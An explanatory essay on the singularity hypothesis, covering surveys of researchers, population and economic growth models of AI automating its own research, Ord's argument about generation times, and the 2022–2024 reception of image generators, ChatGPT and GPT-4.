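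In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reader questioned its default assumption that doubling the available computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, arguing that identical copies would share blind spots. The paper's co-author responded with the example of duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hired more people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be nearly as useful as the same number of new colleagues, but thought that a large company of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both may be right, in which case the feedback loop would start strongly and weaken as the copies multiplied.

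Most of Thorstad's reasons would slow an explosion, but only a hard physical limit or returns that shrink fast enough would stop it. His wording has become slightly more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the working paper, also called *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), but "undersupported" in the published version. Still, he doesn't seem to have changed his mind. He writes in the 2024 text that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and in October 2025 he gave an interview for an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety titled "Against 'The Singularity'".

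### What researchers thought of the argument

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One question described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct:

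| Answer | Probability range | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 43 per cent. The survey question differs somewhat from Chalmers's third premise, which allows decades and concerns intelligence rather than technology in general. Someone who expected an explosion to take thirty years could accept that premise and still answer "quite unlikely". Only about a fifth of the researchers invited responded, and experts in machine learning do not necessarily know how fast technology as a whole can grow.

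AI Impacts asked the question again in 2022, and 54 per cent of respondents chose "about even" or higher. It gave the comparable figure for the first survey as 51 per cent, although the rounded shares in the table add up to 50. A majority also chose "about even" or higher in the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Opinion on when human-level AI would arrive changed much more. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it seems to have persuaded many researchers that Chalmers's first premise would come true sooner, without much changing their views on whether an explosion would follow.

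## Growth models: machines in place of people as the source of ideas

An intelligence explosion requires each round of progress to enlarge the workforce that produces the next. For most of history, population growth met this requirement, because better farming fed more children, some of whom grew up to improve farming again. The population curve that Thorstad used to warn about extrapolation reflects this history, and extending it gave a date for a singularity that did not involve AI.

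### The singularity of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them to a formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The part in brackets is the time left until "doomsday", and as it shrinks to zero, N goes to infinity. For 1975, the time left is 2026.87 minus 1975, or 51.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 49.9, and dividing 179 billion by 49.9 gives 3.59 billion people. The actual population that year was about 4.1 billion.

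The 0.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the resulting title a "public-relations masterpiece". The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. But the curve fitted well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years.

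Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they can talk to each other and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate. Their equation is dA/dt = kA^r with population in place of A and r just above 2. Each doubling then takes about half the time remaining before doomsday, when the population in the formula becomes infinite. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula is much less accurate for the distant past, and puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago.

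| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades the forecast was too low. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found population still ahead of the forecast in 1994. Population then fell behind and never caught up. To match the forecast, it would have had to be growing by 53 per cent a year at the start of 2025, and from about that May each doubling would have had to take less time than a pregnancy. The predicted doomsday has now passed, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét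 múlva világvége?* (2026).

The good fit may also be partly due to the choice of period. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population grew exponentially, and very slowly, until growth became hyperbolic around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030. On this reading, the loop was weak for most of history and strong for about 250 years.

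### How the human loop worked, and how it broke

Coalitions against nature are a vague mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a clearer one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which rests on the fact that a useful idea can help everybody at once. If each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, then technology, A, improves at a percentage rate that depends on the number of people, P:

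dA/dt = gPA

The constant g is the rate of improvement per person. Kremer then followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises until food per person is back at the level of subsistence. In the simplest case, P is proportional to A. Choosing units in which the two are equal and replacing A with P gives

dP/dt = gP²

This is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of 1 instead of his 0.99. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. According to Ord's summary of the evidence, growth over the last million years sped up roughly in proportion to population size.

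Kremer's second test compared regions that had been isolated from one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the much larger population of Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology were in the order the model predicts, with Eurasia first and Tasmania last. The test covers only four cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

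The link that broke was the one from food to people. Better medicine, hygiene and farming kept more children alive, and Origo describes how families responded by having fewer of them, especially once they lived in cities and had contraception. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, just after the doomsday paper appeared, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Von Foerster had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960, and no worldwide mechanism was needed. (Population is still growing because people live longer and many of them are young.)

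The world economy kept growing, but the extra output went into higher incomes instead of more people. AI might close the loop again, because an economy could buy machines to do the work of researchers who were never born. The essayist Scott Alexander made this argument in an essay broadcast by SSC Podcast (2019). He drew on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and called the argument very speculative.

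Machines could also do the work in factories and on farms. In a 2023 literature review, the economists Trammell and Korinek concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own. Most models of an AI singularity nevertheless concentrate on research, which can be automated without building anything first.

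### Jones's equation with machines in it

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, two years after Kremer's paper. Jones had noticed that the number of researchers in rich countries kept rising while economic growth did not. His equation allows for this:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is again the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers work only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29 per cent.

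If L is fixed, A has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones concluded that exponential progress had depended on exponential growth in the number of people.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, as well as people but no better. Let C be the amount of compute they run on, and let A be the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The labour force is then

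L = CA

and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, δC^λ is a constant k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for the harder problems. Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985, with cheaper computers instead of better software.

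The table starts at A = 1 with k = 1 a year. Its first and last columns have the same λ and β, so they differ only in whether the number of researchers grows with A.

| Years | Fixed staff of people (λ = 0.7, β = 0.5, r = 0.5) | AI staff, below the threshold (λ = 0.5, β = 0.7, r = 0.8) | AI staff, above the threshold (λ = 0.7, β = 0.5, r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
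| 2 | 4 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 18.9 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 32 | infinite |

Each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before in the last column, and 15 per cent more in the middle column. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle", terms borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Progress can still be fast in a fizzle, as in the middle column, where software becomes 32 times as efficient in five years.

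The AI researchers in this model do not become more intelligent. Ord points out that it therefore describes an explosion of efficiency or of labour and leaves the intelligence explosion unmodelled. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more.

### Measuring the returns to research

Historical data on AI can be used to estimate whether λ is greater than β. If the number of researchers (L) and efficiency (A) have both grown at steady percentage rates, then λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A, since otherwise progress would have sped up or slowed down. In that case, efficiency has doubled λ/β times for every doubling of researchers. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. If it is above 1, replacing people with software should give accelerating growth.

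Epoch AI estimates that the ratio in the last column of the table is about 1.4 for computer vision. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the first systems able to automate AI research completely might lead to far more advanced ones within months, on the same chips. Progress would also jump at the start, because the available computers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

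These estimates are uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial chance that returns exceed 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but describes the data as weak and the models as badly specified. A is much harder to measure than the number of researchers, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. A much smaller error would be enough to bring a ratio of 1.4 below 1.

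Epoch's second finding raises doubts about what the estimates measure. Much of the progress credited to new algorithms may come from better training data, or from a few innovations that help mainly when developers train with large amounts of compute. Neither kind of progress would necessarily continue at the same rate if AI systems had to find improvements on a fixed stock of chips.

Supporters of these models make more moderate forecasts than the word "infinite" suggests. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They also assume that efficiency has a ceiling, somewhere between a million and ten quadrillion times its starting level. That range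 spans ten orders of magnitude, which shows how little is known about where growth would stop.

Software is also only one of the feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software, the fastest loop, about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for producing more chips.

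Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth can do so together. In a simplified example, suppose that software and chips both have λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, so that neither would produce explosive growth alone. The labour force is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the quality of the chips. If the two improve in step, the labour force is proportional to A², and the exponent on A is 1 + (2 × 0.5) − 0.7 = 1.3. This is well above the threshold of 1, even though ideas are as hard to find as before.

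*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a network of research sectors. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and finds that growth is explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The 5 per cent figure is striking because sceptics usually point to the work outside software that machines cannot yet do. But the result comes from what the paper calls a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress that are themselves uncertain.

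### Scarce compute and slow experiments

The substitution L = CA assumes that a large enough staff can do research by thinking alone. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models. If the stock of chips is fixed, most of a laboratory's million automated researchers might have to wait to use them.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Let K be the number of experiments the laboratory can run, and let K and L both equal 1 at the start. The table shows how total research effort changes when K stays at 1 and only the number of researchers rises.

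| Number of researchers, L | Partly replaceable: √(L × K) | Hard to replace: 2/(1/L + 1/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

In the last column, even unlimited researchers can at most double the effort. Progress speeds up once, and then the exponent on A is 1 − β, the same as with a fixed staff of people. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers would already be heading for an explosion.

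The case in the middle column is less severe but can still change the result. Labour contributes half as much, so r becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.85. Returns to research would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and the estimate for computer vision is no longer high enough.

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute would slow progress, but they think there are ways round it. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for models, so K might rise along with A. If it rose in proportion, r would return to 1.2. Whether K would rise this way seems to be the crux of the dispute. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from small models, each gain in efficiency lets it run more experiments. But if an idea's value shows only in a model of nearly full size, the number of useful tests stays about the same, because developers use better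 algorithms to make the leading models larger or more capable, not to train them with less compute. Epoch's finding that some innovations matter mainly at large scale supports the sceptics.

The historical estimates can't settle this, because the number of chips rose together with the number of researchers. Crediting all past progress to the researchers overstates what they could achieve without more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends testing this directly. A laboratory could, for example, give similar teams very different amounts of compute and compare what they produce.

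In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that fully automating the production of ideas could in principle lead to infinite output at a finite date. They also argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. One essential task that is hard to automate can limit the gains from automating all the others, as in Amdahl's law. Davidson and colleagues answer that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. Both claims can be true, so the remaining disagreement is about how fast machines will take over the last tasks.

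### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

All the models so far use an equation of the form dA/dt = kA^r, in which growth that beats every exponential always reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Let f(A) be the speed of progress at level A. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

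A singularity requires this sum to be finite. For f(A) = A² it is 1/A₀, so the curve has a date. For

dA/dt = kA log A

it is infinite, although the percentage growth rate, k log A, rises for ever. This equation was Kurzweil's. He preferred it in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. It could arise if A is the number of researchers and each of them gets slightly more done when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log A.

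Growth of this kind is doubly exponential. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. Despite this rapid growth, A is finite on every date.

Such cases are rare as long as growth is smooth. Raising A to the power 1.001 brings the singularity back, and making problems slightly harder removes the extra growth. Ord's main argument is that real feedback doesn't work smoothly.

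### One turn at a time

One turn of an AI feedback loop may take months, because a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained it. A smooth equation may therefore describe this loop less well than it describes the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the speaker is 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the volume climbs in steps short enough for a smooth equation to approximate well enough.

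Let Aₙ be the level after n turns. The stepwise version of dA/dt = A² is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With one unit of time per turn, the smooth equation reaches infinity by the end of the first turn, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version never reaches infinity, however steep f is, because any date comes after a finite number of turns and each turn adds a finite amount. Most functions that grow faster than A itself would lead to a singularity in a smooth model, but in steps they give faster-than-exponential growth without one.

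The exception is a loop whose turns keep getting shorter. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth turn, which is the generation time. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The turns add up to a finite time, so that T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a limit. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.
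- The gains add up to infinity. They may shrink from turn to turn, but not so fast that their total has a limit.

Turns that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's four-year sum, meet the first condition. Turns of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they do not meet it, however large the gain from each turn.

Moravec had found the same dividing line in 1999 and 2003, while refining Solomonoff's calculation. He realised that each generation of machines did not have to be twice as fast as the last for the total time to stay finite. If the first generation takes two years and the nth works n² times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total has no limit. The threshold lies just above n, at n × log n × log log n and so on.

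The theorem classifies loops by their behaviour in the infinite limit, which can be a poor guide to the first few years. Ord compares two loops that start with a one-year turn. In the first, turns shrink as 1/n and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, turns shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at A = 1, A passes a 600-digit number in a little over two years in the first loop, while in the second it takes almost nine years to reach 10 and about a century to reach infinity.

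### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. He expects the gains from the shortest generations, such as changes to the software wrapped around a model, to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Eth and Davidson considered systems that shorten their own training, and also expected training time to reach a minimum. Von Foerster's curve reached a similar limit when it implied that populations would double in less than nine months.

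A minimum time per turn of the loop keeps A finite, but A can still grow quickly. Suppose that every turn doubles A, that the first takes twelve months, and that each is a fifth shorter than the one before. With no minimum, infinitely many turns fit into 60 months, so A reaches infinity after five years. Now suppose that no turn can take less than three months. The loop reaches that minimum after seven turns, in just under four years. After five years, A is 2,048 times its starting value. From then on it grows sixteenfold a year, compared with twofold in the first year.

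In the kind of explosion Ord expects, progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. It speeds up as AI shortens the turns, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once they can't get any shorter. It levels off as A nears some ceiling, which might be a limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, far below the limits of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expects friction to turn it into an S-curve well before any singularity. The two largely agree about the outcome, but Ord's floor on turn length gives a reason why growth might stop accelerating long before it nears a ceiling.

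His argument changes how to read the six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues more than it refutes it. Smooth equations can be a good guide while each doubling takes much longer than one turn of the loop. Once the predicted doublings are shorter than the time needed to train a model, the predicted date is meaningless, though most of the growth before that point may still happen.

### What an explosion would look like in the data

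Rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming. If a measure grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. Ord argues that no stretch of data can settle the question, since a later change in the generation time could create a singularity or remove one. Returns above 1 are limited evidence for a singularity.

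*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which feedback arrives after a delay. In this model, a loop sustains itself if a small improvement leads, after one circuit, to more than one improvement of the same size. Rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this threshold. A field with many people and a lot of money can advance fast with hardly any feedback, and a loop can pass the threshold while progress is still slow. Passing it implies only that the loop amplifies small gains for a time.

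The choice of measure can also produce an apparent singularity. Imagine a system that fails on 4 per cent of tasks one year, then on 3, 2, 1 and 0 per cent. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, although the system improves by the same one percentage point each year. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the equations of 1916 went to infinity because of the coordinates physicists had chosen. He believes the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress based on the length of the tasks a system can complete, could go to infinity in much the same way while the system still lacks abilities the tasks don't test.

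He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Those times would show whether the loop was getting shorter, which can't be determined from capability scores alone. Even a loop that never accelerates could cause trouble. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then held steady, the curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

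## 2022 to 2024: image generators and chatbots read as signs

Generation times and returns to research played little part in public discussion when generative models reached a wide audience in 2022. A generative model learns from examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Millions of people tried one, saw it do something they had thought only humans could do, and drew conclusions about where AI was heading.

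### From pictures to the singularity

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its rival Midjourney opened to the public that summer, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence image generators bring delight*, DALL-E soon had more than 1.5 million active users, who made over 2 million images a day. A picture made with Midjourney won an art contest in the United States, and in September the photo agency Getty Images said it would not accept AI-generated pictures. The digital artist Karen X. Cheng still needed hundreds of attempts, at 20 seconds each, to make a good cover for *Cosmopolitan*.

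In *DALL•E 2*, his blog post on the image generator's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took it as a reminder of how hard AI is to predict. Ten years earlier, most people had expected AI to take over physical work first, then office work, and creative work last, if ever. The order now seemed to be the reverse. Altman had shared the older view. Fortune (2023) contrasted a 2014 essay, in which he expected people to keep their lead in creativity, with his later remark that creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought". The blog post discusses jobs, computer interfaces and possible misuse, but not a singularity, and hardly anyone seems to have taken image generators alone as a sign of one.

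Chatbots prompted stronger claims. In June 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient. Google replied that the evidence did not support his claim and put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, wrote the same week that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet while talking to LaMDA. Sentience, the ability to feel, is not part of any of the three senses of "singularity".

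OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it passed a million users in five days. Freethink's 2023 essay *The “Creative Singularity” came and went. Now what should we do?* reports that concern about generative AI had brought "renewed talk of the Singularity". Its author did not think the singularity had arrived, but proposed that artists were living through a smaller "Creative Singularity" that had upset the norms of their work. In a guest article for VentureBeat early in 2023, Gary Grossman, an executive at the public-relations firm Edelman, named Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT and suggested that the new era might be a "foreshock" of the singularity, like a small earthquake before a large one.

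In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable language model, and Microsoft researchers published a paper about it called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The same month, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI systems (Morozov, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). No leading laboratory paused. In May more than 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Neither the letter nor the statement uses the word "singularity".

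The computer scientist Donald Knuth did use it that month, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). Knuth observed that novelists had written for decades about life after a singularity. As far as he knew, none had realised that just before it, machines would be perhaps "0.01% intelligent" and millions of people would be able to talk to them at almost no cost.

The best-known account of the mood is David Streitfeld's New York Times report of 11 June 2023, *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here*. It quotes Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who had been sceptical of self-driving cars and cryptocurrency, on language models: "If this isn't 'the Singularity,' it's certainly a singularity". He meant a step that would speed up art, science and knowledge in general, which is the accelerating-change sense of the word. The report also quotes Musk, who had said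 that people call the arrival of AGI the singularity because it is so hard to predict what follows, which is Vinge's idea of the singularity as a horizon. Neither man claimed that machines were designing their successors.

The next day, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* reported that the idea was "having a new moment", but rated the threat minimal and advised readers to distrust extreme claims until independent researchers could examine the systems. The usual meaning later narrowed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which covered AI executives' claims that the singularity had arrived, defined the term as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution.

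### How a diffusion model makes a picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to clean up damaged ones. In training, a program takes a picture with a caption and mixes in random noise, like the speckle on an untuned television. For each pixel:

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. The neural network receives the noisy picture, the amount of noise and the caption, and estimates the noise. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and a = 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.34. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −0.5, rearranging the formula gives back 0.8. The network relies on clues in the surrounding pixels and the caption, since one pixel alone is not enough. If the caption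 mentions a cat, a faint dark triangle is more likely to be an ear than noise. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and it repeats this over hundreds of millions of pictures.

To make a new picture, the process runs without an original:

1. The program fills a grid with pure random noise.
2. The network estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the user's description.
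3. The program removes some of that estimated noise.
4. It repeats steps two and three, typically a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains.

The early rounds settle the broad layout and the later ones fill in the detail. Most systems make each estimate twice, with the description and without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture fits the words more closely. A different starting grid gives a different picture, so Cheng could try hundreds of times. Stable Diffusion saves enough computation to run on a home computer by working on a compressed version of the picture, with about a fiftieth as many numbers. A second network then expands the compressed version into the full picture.

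### How a language model writes a reply

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. After "The kettle is", it might give "boiling" 40 per cent, "on" 25 per cent and "empty" 5 per cent, with the rest spread over tens of thousands of others. The program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 300-word reply takes at least 300 runs of the network.

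Training uses existing text, so the correct next word is always known. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that word. If the word was "boiling", the penalty is 0.92 for a probability of 40 per cent and 0.22 for 80 per cent. The training program adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. Grammar helps to lower it, and so do facts, arithmetic and some idea of what a character in a story is likely to do.

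The resulting model will continue any document, whether or not anyone wants it continued. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI further trained such a model on sample conversations written by people, then on people's rankings of alternative replies. A ChatGPT reply is therefore a likely continuation of a transcript in which the next speaker is a helpful assistant.

Both procedures hide part of an example and adjust a neural network until it is good at filling in what is missing. Some image generators also work like language models. The first DALL-E, from January 2021, produced pictures piece by piece, as a language model produces text, and OpenAI returned to that approach in March 2025 for the image generator in ChatGPT.

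### One method, many abilities

Kaplan and Grossman gave impressions more than arguments, but the events they were reacting to do support a serious one:

1. One general method, training a large neural network to fill in what is missing, works for pictures, conversation and computer code.
2. It improves with more data and compute, without a new theory for each task.
3. It reached abilities that people had thought distinctively human sooner than they expected.
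4. AI research depends on abilities of the same kind, such as writing programs, reading papers and proposing experiments.
5. More data and compute will therefore probably produce systems that can do AI research, and their work will start the feedback loop.

Image generators support the first step. They play no part in designing AI, but their success was some evidence that the same method would work elsewhere.

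The second step had good support by 2022, and critics who disputed the way people described it did not really undermine it. Many researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which larger models had and smaller ones seemed to lack completely. Streitfeld describes a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford, who called these abilities a "mirage" caused by the way researchers measured them. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right to score a point:

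| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. This makes the progress of 2022 and 2023 less mysterious, but also easier to extrapolate. If ability rises smoothly with scale, a current model's failure is weaker evidence that the next model will fail.

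Whether the third step is true depends on whose expectations count. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Microsoft team, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that as a student he had expected a program to beat people at Go by about 2020 and to handle language perhaps twenty years after that. By his account, both happened in the 2010s. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 352 researchers Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by about 2023, and ChatGPT arrived close to that date. Progress as a whole still surprised forecasters and researchers, who in 2022 and 2023 moved their dates for human-level AI much earlier.

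The fourth step is the least certain. Research also takes weeks of planning, the discipline to abandon a mistaken idea, and the ability to discover things nobody knew. The Microsoft team's own tests showed that language models were poor at all of these in 2023.

### The unicorn

Bubeck's team had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They first tested it with mathematical puzzles and poetry, but could not rule out that it was adapting answers from the internet. Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, then asked it to draw one in TikZ, a programming language that mathematicians use for diagrams. He chose this task because he thought nobody would have put a TikZ unicorn online for the model to copy. GPT-4 had to write code that positioned ovals, lines and triangles by their coordinates. The drawing was crude, but it had a head, a horn, legs and a tail in roughly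 the right places.

The second half of the test was better designed. Michael Eisenstein writes in *A test of artificial intelligence* that the researchers heavily altered the code, deleted the horn, and asked GPT-4 to restore the unicorn. It had to work out which shapes formed the head, where the horn went, and which way it pointed. GPT-4 succeeded, and Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

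The repair is evidence against simple copying, since a stored drawing would have been little use for fixing code that somebody had just rearranged. But the test used only one animal, chosen by a researcher who was already looking for something impressive. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they did not know which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. When training data are secret, it is also hard to show that something was not in them. Google's researchers had put an identifying code in BIG-bench, their large collection of tests, to reveal whether a model had seen the tests in training. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

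The team also reported that GPT-4 could not solve a Sudoku puzzle and did badly when asked to change one digit in a sum to reach a new total. For example, to raise 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 from 588 to 591, the 7 has to become an 8, and the natural way to find this is to try several changes before answering. GPT-4 instead named a digit at once, usually the wrong one. The mistake then became part of the text it was continuing, so GPT-4 tended to justify the answer in what it wrote next. In August 2023 another researcher, Konstantine Arkoudas, tested GPT-4 on 21 problems of his own and concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

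Bubeck and Arkoudas were both too sure, and later models have made most of their disagreement out of date. From September 2024, OpenAI and then other developers released models trained to write out long working, including false starts, before answering. This directly addresses the digit problem, because the model can test a change and reject it. Bubeck had also said that GPT-4 was not proving theorems that people did not know how to prove. He thought it plausible, but not certain, that AI would do so, and by 2026 AI systems had.

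### How far the forecasts moved

The clearest record of how people read these events comes from forecasts.

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | 2040s, early 2022 | 2033 in April 2022, about 2025 in March 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey: machines can take over every occupation | 2164, in 2022 | 2116, in 2023 |

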